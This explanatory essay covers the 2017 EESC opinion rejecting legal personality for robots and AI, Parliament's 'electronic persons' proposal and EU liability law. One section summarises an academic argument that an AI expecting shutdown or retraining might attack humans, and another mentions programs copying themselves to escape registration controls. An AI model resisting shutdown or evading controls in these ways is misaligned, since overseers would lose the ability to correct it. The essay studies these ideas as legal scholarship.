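# The 2017 EESC opinion against legal personality for AI and for human command

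## The Parliament's proposal and the committee's opinion

On 31 May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union, adopted an opinion on artificial intelligence drafted by Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of its Workers' Group. The committee opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI. It also called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which people keep control of machines and decide whether, when and how to use AI. The committee was responding on legal personality to the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. In that resolution, Parliament had asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with the damage that robots cause, including making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible in their own right for the harm they do.

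The EESC advises the EU institutions but has no vote on EU law. Its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil-society groups, and they tell the institutions what those groups think of a policy. The institutions must consult the committee on some subjects, but they do not have to follow its advice. Each opinion has a rapporteur, the member who drafts it and defends it, first in a specialised section of the committee and then before the full assembly. Many opinions answer a request. For instance, five weeks after the AI opinion, the Commission consulted the committee on its plans for the digital economy, and the EESC responded with *Digital Single Market/Mid-term review*. The AI opinion was an own-initiative opinion, meaning the committee chose the subject itself.

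### Persons and liability

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which includes owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Companies have it, so in Austria their creditors can in principle turn only to the company and its assets, according to USP's *Liability of decision-makers*, a guide on the government's business portal. A sole trader, by contrast, is liable for business debts with everything he or she owns. A company's managing director can still become personally liable by culpably neglecting the duty of care.

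Legislatures grant legal personality for a purpose and have wide discretion over who or what receives it, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out. Companies have it, though nobody takes this as a sign that they think or feel. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that most legal systems could confer personality on AI but none is required to.

The 2017 dispute was about who pays when a robot injures someone or damages property. Under fault liability, people pay for harm they could have foreseen and avoided. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the damage and what caused it, whether or not anyone was careless. Product liability, which in 2017 rested on a 1985 EU directive, makes the producer pay without proof of carelessness if the victim proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under each of these rules, the party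 that pays is a human being or an organisation with legal personality. A robot could not itself be liable, as members of Parliament acknowledged in the preamble to the 2017 resolution.

### From Delvaux's draft to paragraph 59(f)

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee brought the idea of changing that to the plenary. The committee had set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. Its rapporteur was Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. Her draft, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016, exactly a year before the EESC's vote.

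In paragraph 31 of the draft Delvaux listed six legal solutions for the Commission to explore in its impact assessment, the study of likely effects that it carries out before proposing a law. Five of the six concerned money and records:

- compulsory insurance for producers or owners;
- a compensation fund;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users where such a fund exists;
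- a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot;
- a public register linking each robot to its fund.

The sixth, in paragraph 31(f), was a new legal status under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage they cause.

The word "rights" was deliberate. Under paragraph 31(b), the compensation fund would primarily have covered uninsured damage, but it could also have taken in payments made to robots for their services and made investments or donations in the robot's interest. In the recitals, the lettered reasons at the start of the text, Delvaux asked whether the law should regard robots as "natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects" or create a new category for them, with its own rights and duties. According to the draft's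 recital S, whether robots should have a legal status at all was an increasingly urgent question.

Over the next eight months the Legal Affairs Committee toned this down. The clause already has its final wording in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee tabled on 27 January 2017, and the plenary did not change it. It became paragraph 59(f) of the 2017 resolution and differs from Delvaux's draft in three places. It asks the Commission to consider creating the status only "in the long run". It describes electronic persons as "responsible for making good any damage they may cause" and no longer mentions specific rights. The draft provided for applying electronic personality wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, which the final text changes to "possibly applying".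 The final text also omits the robot's investments and earnings from the paragraph on the fund, and the list running from natural persons to objects from the recital.

But removing the word "rights" left open whether an electronic person could own property, which is the least it would need to be able to do to pay compensation itself. At the time, the law firm CMS asked in *Do robots have rights?*, a note on the resolution for clients, whether a robot should acquire assets to back its liability, and how it could do so. Parliament did not answer this in paragraph 59(f).

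A less famous change, in what became paragraph 56, matters as much. Delvaux had proposed that, once the responsible parties were known, a robot's greater capacity to learn or act autonomously should lower everyone else's responsibility, while a longer "education" should increase its "teacher's" responsibility. In the adopted version, greater autonomy no longer reduces anyone's share and instead, like longer training, increases the trainer's responsibility. The committee also added that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Reading paragraph 59(f) without paragraph 56 gives the impression that Parliament was much keener on electronic persons than it was.

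The Legal Affairs Committee also softened its position on ordinary liability rules. Delvaux had wanted strict liability to be the general rule for damage caused by robots, but the 2017 resolution left the Commission to evaluate whether that or a "risk management approach" would work better. Under the risk management approach, whoever is in a position to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences is liable.

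Parliament's proposals were not law. The Commission proposes EU legislation, and Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask it for a proposal. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons, as CMS explained to its clients. Paragraph 59(f) was the last of six options that Parliament wanted the Commission to examine when preparing a directive, which the Commission was free not to propose. The options could be combined, since insurance, a fund and a register can operate together, with or without electronic persons. The words "such as" before the list also left room for other solutions.

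### The vote in Parliament

The plenary vote on the resolution was 396 in favour and 123 against, with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's news report on the vote, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, gives these figures, as does CMS. The minutes of the sitting, published in Polish as *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list by name the 123 members who voted against and the 85 who abstained. The European Parliament's online summary of the procedure, *Civil law rules on robotics*, wrongly gives 451 votes in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. Most of the liberal group voted against, and more than half of the abstentions came from the European Conservatives and Reformists.

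The 396 members who voted in favour were voting on a long text that also covered driverless cars, care robots, drones, data protection and a code of conduct for engineers, so the figure does not measure support for electronic persons. The hardest fight seems to have been over jobs and welfare. Compared with the Legal Affairs Committee's report, the adopted resolution lacks a recital on taxing the work of robots, a call for debate on a general basic income, and a seventh option in paragraph 59, which would have helped consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers. In a tweet quoted by Agence Europe, Delvaux blamed the result on a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". Members held separate roll calls on several of the recitals about the autonomy and legal nature of robots, and kept those recitals.

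### The opinion of 31 May 2017

The EESC decided to write about AI on 22 September 2016, after Delvaux had published her draft but almost five months before Parliament voted. The opinion therefore did not begin as a response to the 2017 resolution, and its contents reflect this. Its subtitle gives the subject as the consequences of AI for the digital single market, production, consumption, employment and society. The committee's section for the single market, production and consumption approved the text on 4 May 2017. The full assembly adopted it on 31 May by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, and the Official Journal published it on 31 August as 2017/C 288/01.

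In *Livestream*, a notice posted on the website Robohub on the day of the debate, Perlongo (2017) told readers to expect conflicting views, especially on legal personality for robots. The final count shows little sign of such a conflict, with only three votes against the opinion. But the members too were voting on a whole text, so more than three may have had doubts about the clause on legal personality.

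The EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017) is nine pages long in the Polish edition of the Official Journal. The committee named eleven areas in which AI already posed problems for society: ethics, safety, privacy, transparency, work, education and skills, inequality and inclusion, law and regulation, government and democracy, warfare, and superintelligence. It recommended a code of ethics for the development and use of AI, and standards for testing whether a system is safe and whether people can understand and explain its decisions. It also proposed a European certificate for systems that pass, and open-source infrastructure to reduce five American companies' control over the technology. It wanted governments, employers and unions to work out together which jobs AI would affect, and when. The committee also backed the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons.

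Most of the committee's concerns were about systems already in use in 2017. Its examples were software that helps to assess mortgage applications or guide the police, toys and household appliances that send personal data to their makers, and algorithms that select the news people see. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, came last among the eleven areas. The committee called discussion of superintelligence important but thought it was overshadowing the debate on the effects of present applications, and it wanted to avoid both doom-mongering and playing the matter down. At the end of the opinion, it asked policymakers, industry, unions and academics to watch together for sudden leaps in ability that might signal general AI, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, so that governments could act in time.

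Legal personality takes up very little of the opinion's nine pages. It appears among the recommendations, in paragraph 1.12, after the committee's request for a review of EU legislation in six fields, from transport to energy. In a January 2019 position paper, the EESC (2019) repeated that it "opposes the introduction of a form of legal personality for robots or AI". The committee's grounds, given in a single sentence, are that personality would weaken liability law and invite abuse. The longer argument is in paragraph 3.33, which opens with the general question of who should pay when a self-learning system does harm. In paragraph 3.31, on sharing the gains from AI, the committee also noted the danger of shifting responsibility for AI systems onto an entity that nobody could effectively hold to account.

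The committee did not publicise the point either. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention legal personality. The headline called for a human-in-command approach, and most of the text covered Muller's remarks on control, standards and work.

The EESC's opposition in paragraph 3.33 is broader than Parliament's proposal. The EESC accurately described the proposal as a request to look into the possibility of an electronic personality for robots. Parliament had in mind "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots", and its definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so a program without a body of its own would not have qualified. The EESC rejected every form of legal personality for both robots and AI systems, and set no date for reopening the question.

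## The case for electronic persons

The proposal that the EESC rejected was meant to address cases where a robot harms someone and nobody has to compensate the victim. In the recitals of the 2017 resolution, the European Parliament accepted that the ordinary rules on fault and defective products already cover much of the harm that robots do, but it worried about robots that keep learning after they are sold.

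### The liability gap

Such a robot learns from its own experience, which no other robot quite shares, so its behaviour becomes to some degree unpredictable, even to the people who built it. If it hurts someone in a way that nobody expected, a claim for carelessness fails because the maker, the owner and the user could not have foreseen the accident. A claim under the 1985 product liability directive may fail too. Parliament read the directive as covering only manufacturing defects, but this robot may have left the factory without a defect and learnt the harmful behaviour a year later. In recital AF, Parliament concluded that once robots take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation".

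The European Parliament was less sure that ordinary liability rules are insufficient than its conclusion suggests. In the 2016 draft, its rapporteur had written that a robot's autonomy makes those rules insufficient, and that new ones should settle how a machine can be responsible, "partly or entirely", for what it does. In the adopted recital AB, members only asked whether the ordinary rules are sufficient, though in recital AF they kept the statement that these rules are insufficient. Between those recitals, they conceded that makers, owners and users could be strictly liable, which would give the victim someone to sue. The size of the liability gap depends largely on how far that strict liability extends.

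In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), the legal theorist Gunther Teubner considered software agents, which need no robot body, and distinguished three risks: programs make decisions on their own, people and programs work closely together, and computer systems are closely integrated with one another. Parliament's recitals mostly concern the first. Electronic personhood is harder to apply to the third. If a dozen linked programs cause a loss together, the victim may be unable to say which of them did it, and making each one a legal person would not help.

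Parliament saw a similar gap in contract law. According to recital AG, the traditional rules do not apply to machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate the terms, conclude the contract and decide whether and how to carry it out. A contract needs parties who agree to it, and the owner of such a machine may never have seen the terms. If the machine were an electronic person, it could be the party. This half of Parliament's case is weaker. Software already concludes trades and negotiates contracts for people, as the law professor Simon Chesterman points out in *From Slaves to Synths?*. Laws such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make the results valid without treating the software as a person.

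### How a claim would run

An electronic person without assets could not pay for damage it caused, so the idea makes sense only together with the other options in paragraph 59. Parliament did not explain how to combine them, but one arrangement is fairly natural.

Suppose a gardening company's mowing robot has learnt its rounds over two summers. One morning it drives through a neighbour's glasshouse and does €30,000 of damage to the glass and the orchids inside. Inspectors find no defect, and nobody at the manufacturer or the gardening company was careless.

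Before the robot went into service, its producer or owner would have had to insure it. Parliament's model was car insurance, which covers the mistakes of a human driver, but a robot policy would have to take into account everyone in the chain. The manufacturer, the programmer and the gardening company would also have paid into a compensation fund. Parliament left open whether they should pay once, when the robot was sold, or regularly during its life.

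The neighbour would start by looking up the robot's registration number in a public EU register. The register would show what kind of fund stood behind the robot, who paid into it and in what role, and the limit on liability for damage to property, say €20,000. The neighbour would still have to prove the damage and show that the robot caused it. Parliament also proposed a "black box" that would help with this by recording what an advanced robot does and the logic that contributed to its decisions.

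The neighbour would claim against the robot. Its insurer, or the fund if no insurance covered the accident, would pay no more than €20,000. The manufacturer, the programmer and the gardening company would have limited liability in return for their contributions, so the neighbour would bear the remaining €10,000. This cap would not apply if the robot had run into the neighbour, because in paragraph 52 Parliament ruled out restricting compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except for damage to property.

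Legal personality adds a liable party to the insurance, the fund and the register. A liability insurer pays when the policyholder is liable, and if Parliament was right about the gap, nobody in the example is liable. A legislature could make the owner or producer strictly liable, or let the fund pay without establishing who is liable. It could instead make the robot liable, so that a court could order payment without finding that any human being or company had done wrong.

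### A tool like the company

This scheme does not require a robot to feel or understand anything. Parliament described a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature" and listed the absence of biological life among the characteristics of a smart robot. It also dropped a phrase from Delvaux's draft about robots that might one day become self-aware.

Supporters of electronic personhood usually have the limited liability company in mind. Three weeks after Delvaux's draft, the Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an argument that the law might eventually have to give AI systems a separate legal existence to unlock AI's full potential. The liability of their designers, manufacturers and owners would be limited, as it is in a corporation. The reasoning is that a firm facing unlimited claims for behaviour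 it cannot predict may decide not to build the machine.

Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard distinguish two kinds of legal person in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*. Companies are "fictional" persons, which the law creates and can abolish. Human beings are persons because of facts about their nature, such as their dignity, and the law only recognises their personhood. An electronic person of the kind proposed in 2017 would be a fictional person, like a company.

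The public may oppose electronic personhood. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 online users about eleven rights that future AI systems and robots might have. These included the three that an electronic person would need most: to sue and be sued, to hold assets and to make contracts. Participants generally supported only protection from cruel treatment and opposed the other ten rights. Their views of those ten improved after a few minutes' reading, most of all when they read about non-human entities that already have rights.

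### From Solum to the Law Commission

Lawyers had been discussing the idea for a quarter of a century before the 2017 resolution. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asked whether an AI could become a legal person. Solum considered the question "only theoretical" at the time, because no program had capacities that would justify a serious inquiry by a court. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* recounts one of Solum's two thought experiments, about what the law might require before it let an AI serve as an independent trustee. Trusteeship is a good test case because a trustee holds property, manages it for someone else and can be sued for managing it badly.

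*Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a 2025 discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, likewise examines personality without recommending it. Like Parliament, the commission was worried about cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does (quoted in Legal Cheek, 2025). The law firm Wiggin reports that the commission thought personality would fill such gaps and might encourage innovation. But the commission called the option "perhaps radical", according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, and doubted that any current system was advanced enough. It expected the option to attract more attention if the technology progressed quickly. Parliament had something similar in mind in 2017 when it wrote "in the long run".

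### Programs without owners

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* for legal personality, but only for some systems. In Parliament's hardest case, everyone may know who made and owns the robot and still find none of them liable. For Leibo and colleagues, the hardest case is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. In other cases, an owner may hide behind shell companies, or the code may come from contributors all over the world. A rule that every AI must have a responsible owner does not help when nobody can find the owner, which Leibo and colleagues expect to happen often.

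They treat personality as a bundle of rights and duties, from which lawmakers can choose only those needed for a particular problem. An ownerless program might have to register before it could do business, and a court could then cancel the registration or seize the program's working capital. For programs with known owners, they suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner let a slave trade with and that capped the owner's liability. An AI agent would similarly have registered capital or insurance, which comes close to Parliament's scheme. They also recognize that a program could escape these controls by copying itself and registering under a new name, much as the people behind an indebted company can close it and open another. Registrars would therefore have to record which program came from which.

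Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the ship. They argue that maritime law makes a ship a kind of person, because a court can arrest it and, if its owners stay away, have it sold to pay a claim. Alexander, Simon and Pinard see such proceedings as a way for courts to deal with property whose owners are absent or unknown. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, the court did not hold the casks responsible for anything. If this reading is right, a court could seize an ownerless program's money without making the program a person.

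### Rights as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to go much further. Their proposal covers artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. To protect human beings, they would give these systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as companies can.

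In their model, people and an AI with different goals can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking earns more points whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. The threat of punishment does not help, because the AI already expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it. A right not to be shut down does not reliably help either. People give something up by respecting it, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

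With enforceable contracts, the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks, and each exchange brings both of them 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges, each has more than the 5,000 points that a one-sided attack would have brought. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this does not guarantee peace, since a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. They also leave out discounting, the lower value that people put on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. With their figures, this is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points. They stress that the figures are schematic, but their argument holds only if trade is frequent or valuable enough to outweigh what an attack would bring.

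Salib and Goldstein also argue that an AI with its own money could pay for the damage it causes. An AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose by breaking a rule, but a court can fine an AI that has money or bar it from some kinds of business. In their view, rights therefore make duties enforceable. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had taken the opposite approach, removing "specific rights" from Delvaux's clause but keeping the duty to make good any damage. Because wealth could also make an AI more dangerous, Salib and Goldstein would attach conditions to the rights, such as a ban on investing in weapons or political influence.

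### The AI's own interests

None of these arguments assumes that an AI has interests that matter morally. Chesterman calls such reasons for personality "instrumental" and separates them from "inherent" reasons, which concern whether an entity deserves protection for its own sake. Salib and Goldstein think that even people who worry about AI suffering should put less weight on inherent reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether moral standing requires consciousness or the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and scientists disagree about how consciousness arises. Salib and Goldstein also point to factory farming as evidence of how little people will give up for animals that can suffer. If an AI had interests, the right to own property and choose its contracts would let it look after them.

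Leibo and colleagues also set consciousness aside but still see a reason to protect some systems. They imagine a family that has talked for decades with an AI model of its late matriarch, built from her diaries and messages. The family might want the law to prevent the model's deletion because of its place in their lives, whether or not it feels anything. Leibo and colleagues cite as a precedent New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has been a legal person since 2017 and which local Māori regard as an ancestor.

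A legislature's reason for granting AI rights affects what it can later undo. Salib and Goldstein argue that if people grant these rights for the sake of human safety, overriding them for the same purpose has lower moral stakes. A legislature could not make this argument about rights it had recognised because of what the AI is.

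## The committee's case against legal personality, and how far it holds

The EESC makes almost its whole case against electronic persons in paragraph 3.33 of the opinion. The paragraph is a few sentences long and contains no figures, examples or references to other work, so readers have to partly reconstruct the argument before they can test it.

### Paragraph 3.33

The committee started from the preventive effect of liability law. A company that has to pay for the damage its product does has a financial reason to make the product safe before selling it. The EESC warned that this effect could disappear if liability moved from the maker to the robot. This is moral hazard, in which a party has less reason to take care because someone else is liable for the harm, and the committee called it unacceptable. In paragraph 1.12 it applied the point to the use of AI as well as its development. An owner,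 for example, has less reason to supervise a robot if they will never have to pay for its accidents.

The committee's second objection was that people could misuse legal personality. It did not say how, but a company could, for instance, register its most dangerous robots as electronic persons with hardly any money, leaving victims with nobody else to sue.

It then rejected the comparison with limited companies because, it said, a natural person is always ultimately liable in the case of a company.

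Finally, the committee asked for a study of how far existing law already settles who pays when a self-learning system does harm. The study was to cover national and EU rules on product liability and strict liability, as well as "eigen schuld", the term in the EESC's Dutch text for a victim's own contribution to the damage. New rules would be needed only if the existing ones fell short. The committee could consistently reject legal personality before the study was done, because its objections concern how personality would affect people's behaviour. If those objections are right, they hold even if the study finds a gap in existing law.

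The committee kept to this position in its 2020 opinion, *White paper on Artificial Intelligence*, for which Muller was also the rapporteur. The opinion repeated that personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". The assembly adopted it by 207 votes to none, with 6 abstentions.

### Nevejans, the open letter and Bryson

Parliament had already heard some of these objections from its own expert. The Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned a study of Delvaux's draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, who finished it in October 2016. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) argued that the new status fails whether or not a human being acts for the electronic person. If someone does, the status is needlessly complicated and achieves nothing. If nobody does, the robot must act in law by itself, which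 a machine without consciousness or a will of its own cannot do.

The first half of the dilemma would apply equally to companies, which also have human beings behind them. Yet a company's legal personality is useful because it keeps the company's money and debts separate from theirs. Nevejans argued more convincingly that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than a liable robot. She also asked whether a farm robot with rights could demand leave, or a care robot a salary. That objection applied to the "specific rights" in Delvaux's draft, which the Legal Affairs Committee removed a few months later.

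In spring 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018) at Utrecht University. Counts of the signatories differ, probably because people kept adding their names. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) gives 156, and the French magazine UP' gives 220. The signatories argued that a robot's status could not derive from that of a company, since a company has natural persons who represent and direct it. They also thought science fiction had led Parliament to overestimate robots. They called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as quoted in Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). Unlike the comparison with companies, the complaint about overestimated robots depends on the state of the technology, and it has lost force since 2018.

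Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed the committee's point about abuse in a 2017 article. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) summarises their fear that electronic persons would serve as liability shields for people who deserve to be held liable. They pointed out that lawmakers who created new kinds of legal person in the past sometimes ended up with entities that victims could sue but that had no money, or that had money but escaped all control.

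### What a maker would save by being careful

A numerical example can test the argument about incentives. Suppose a company makes warehouse robots that have a 5 per cent chance of starting a fire and doing €100 million of damage to property. A safer battery would cost the company €2 million and reduce the chance to 1 per cent. The expected damage (the probability multiplied by the amount) would fall from €5 million to €1 million. A maker liable for all the damage would therefore fit the battery, because spending €2 million would cut its expected liability by €4 million.

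Suppose instead that only the robots are liable and that they have a fund of €10 million. The maker has paid for the fund and gets back whatever is left. The most it can lose is €10 million, so the safer battery reduces its expected loss from €500,000 to €100,000. The battery costs €2 million and saves the maker only €400,000, so the maker does not fit it. Warehouse owners bear most of the extra risk. With these figures, the fund would have to hold at least €50 million for the battery to be worth its price to the maker.

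The result depends on who pays and how, as the table shows. It leaves out the price of the battery and the insurer's own costs.

| Arrangement | Maker's expected cost without the safer battery | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker liable for everything | €5m | €1m | €4m |
| Only the robots' €10m fund liable | €0.5m | €0.1m | €0.4m |
| Full insurance, premium follows the risk | €5m | €1m | €4m |
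| Full insurance, same premium for every maker | fixed premium | same premium | nothing |
| Fund pays the first €10m, maker pays the rest | €5m | €1m | €4m |

The committee is right about a robot that has too little money to pay for the damage and is the only party liable. But legal personality can leave the maker with a strong incentive to prevent harm if either insurance covers all the damage and the premium rises with the risk, or the maker stays liable for whatever the fund cannot pay.

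Insurers can match the premium to the risk only if they can tell a safe robot from a dangerous one. They have decades of accident records for cars but very few for new robots that keep learning after they are sold, the kind for which Parliament thought electronic personhood might be necessary. Until those records exist, keeping the maker liable is the more dependable of the two solutions.

Nothing in paragraph 59(f) indicates that the European Parliament intended to release the maker from responsibility. Parliament wrote that electronic persons would be responsible for damage, without adding that anyone else would cease to be. Paragraph 59(c) comes closest to what the committee feared, because it offers limited liability in return for paying into a fund or jointly taking out insurance. A legislature could adopt that clause without making a robot a person, and the moral hazard would be the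 same. The one-off fee that Parliament considered in paragraph 59(d) could make it worse, since a maker who has already paid a flat fee saves nothing by fitting the battery. The committee did not mention either clause in paragraph 3.33.

Parliament also limited the danger through paragraph 52, which protects compensation for harm other than property damage. If one of the robots injured a warehouse worker, a limit of €10 million could not reduce the compensation the worker was entitled to. But paragraph 52 does not settle who would pay any amount above the limit, and a right to full compensation is of little use against a robot whose fund is empty.

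The problem also existed before robots. A small manufacturer whose entire assets are worth €10 million has the same weak incentive as the maker with the €10 million fund, because it cannot lose more than it has. A large manufacturer can put itself in the same position by selling its riskiest products through a thinly funded subsidiary. Electronic persons would have given it another, perhaps cheaper, way to do this. The committee's first two objections are to liability without enough money behind it, and a legislature could meet them by requiring a minimum fund or insurance, for robots as for companies.

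### Is there always a person behind a company?

The committee's claim about companies is its weakest. If it means that some human being always has to pay in the end, it is wrong. Shareholders normally lose no more than they have invested. In its 2016 article, the Future of Life Institute explains that this limit was one of the purposes of the modern corporation, because companies whose owners were liable for everything rarely had more than a handful of owners and could not raise enough money for large projects. Directors generally pay only for their own wrongdoing, not for whatever the company cannot pay. If a careful company goes bankrupt after an accident, the victims may get nothing.

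Courts sometimes pierce the corporate veil, making the people behind a company pay when those people have abused its legal form. Long Finance's *Endowing AI with legal personality is not the same* suggests that claimants could pursue an AI's designers, makers, owners or users in the same way. But veil piercing is an exception to limited liability, and a victim cannot count on it.

Nevejans and the signatories of the open letter had a weaker version of the claim in mind, that a company always has human beings acting for it. Two months before the committee's vote, a contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2017) likewise argued that corporations act "through" humans, who sit on the boards whose actions count as the company's. This matters for prevention because a court can fine a director, ban him from running companies or imprison him. A year after the opinion, Muller made a similar argument about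 criminal law. In Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she calls criminal liability for machines absurd and says that "there will always be a natural person to pursue".

Even the weaker version is true largely because legislatures have made it so. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director. A legislature that created electronic persons could also require each to have a human representative. The European Parliament did not propose such a requirement in paragraph 59(f), so the committee's objection to that proposal was fair, but it does not justify ruling out every form of legal personality.

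Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that in some US states a company may not need any humans. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. Someone founds an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then leaves, and the program controls a company that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Under the model statute that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads the statute as allowing the operating agreement to override this rule.

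Other American lawyers have disagreed about whether this works. Matthew Scherer argued in reply that Bayern misreads the statutes and that they do not let an LLC continue permanently without members. Lynn LoPucki accepted that the method works but thought it dangerous, because criminals could use such companies and states that compete for company registrations would be slow to stop them. If Bayern and LoPucki are right, the committee's statement about companies is false even in its weaker form, at least in those states. But their argument strengthens the committee's objection about abuse, because it describes a legal person with nobody behind it for a court to punish.

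Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, criticises supporters of electronic personhood for treating the legal personality of companies as though it had caused no problems. The committee opposed electronic personhood but made much the same mistake. Limited companies do leave some victims unpaid, and legislatures accept this because they value the investment that limited liability makes possible. To reject the comparison with companies properly, the committee would have had to show that investment in robots does not need the same encouragement, or that legal personality for robots would leave more victims unpaid.

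### What existing law covers

Finally, the committee asked whether existing law already determines who pays. In response to Parliament's worry about unforeseeable behaviour, Avila Negri objects that machines under direct human control also produce results that nobody predicted, and that a maker who cannot predict everything can still predict some things. The maker of the warehouse robots, for example, knows that batteries can catch fire, even if it cannot predict which robot will burn or when.

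EU bodies soon came to share the committee's view. The Commission had asked the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies whether liability law was adequate. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality. It argued that an existing person or company is almost always responsible for the risk, and that where none is, it is better to place new duties on people and companies than to create a new kind of legal person. It also noted that an electronic person would need its own money, which would in effect cap liability. The group still found existing law inadequate. Among other things, it recommended strict liability for those who operate risky technology in public places, and wanted producers to be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they still control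 the updates. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* predicted that the Commission might "turn a deaf ear" to Parliament's earlier request.

By then Parliament itself was changing its mind. Its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The resolution proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems, with compensation under this strict liability limited to €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for damage to property. This kept the limit on liability that causes the moral hazard, even without electronic persons. In the warehouse robot example, an operator facing only that €1 million would save just €40,000 by preventing fires,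 a tenth of what the maker saved with the robots' fund.

The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah went further and passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny personhood to AI. Legislators in other states have introduced similar bills.

The EU's main reform so far is Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise later from updates under their control. If a case is so technical that the victim would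 find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. The directive closes much of the gap that Parliament described in 2017 and leaves the risk with the producer, as the committee wanted.

A second reform, the AI Liability Directive, also failed. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* welcomed the proposal as an improvement in victims' rights but called for clearer definitions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend on national law.

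Some harms remain hard to compensate. The new Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program therefore has to rely on other laws, and often has to find out how the program works. The directive also excludes property used only for business. If a robot mower drives into a glasshouse, a hobby gardener can use the directive to claim against the manufacturer, but a commercial orchid grower cannot. Unless a member state has decided otherwise, manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence may matter more for systems that learn than for ordinary products.

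Legislatures can deal with most of these cases without electronic persons. They could make the firm that uses the hiring program strictly liable as easily as they could make the program liable, and the firm already has money. Where they do not want to blame anyone, they could require insurance instead. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, proposed a compulsory scheme that would let victims of robot accidents claim directly against the insurer. The insurer alone would be strictly liable, and a separate fund would pay if the robot was uninsured or nobody could trace it. The victim would not have to show that the robot, its maker or its owner was liable.

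The ownerless programs that concern Leibo and colleagues are a harder case. Nobody pays premiums for an uninsured program, so other people would have to finance the fund that compensates its victims. The committee did not consider this case in 2017.

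## What human in command meant and what became of it

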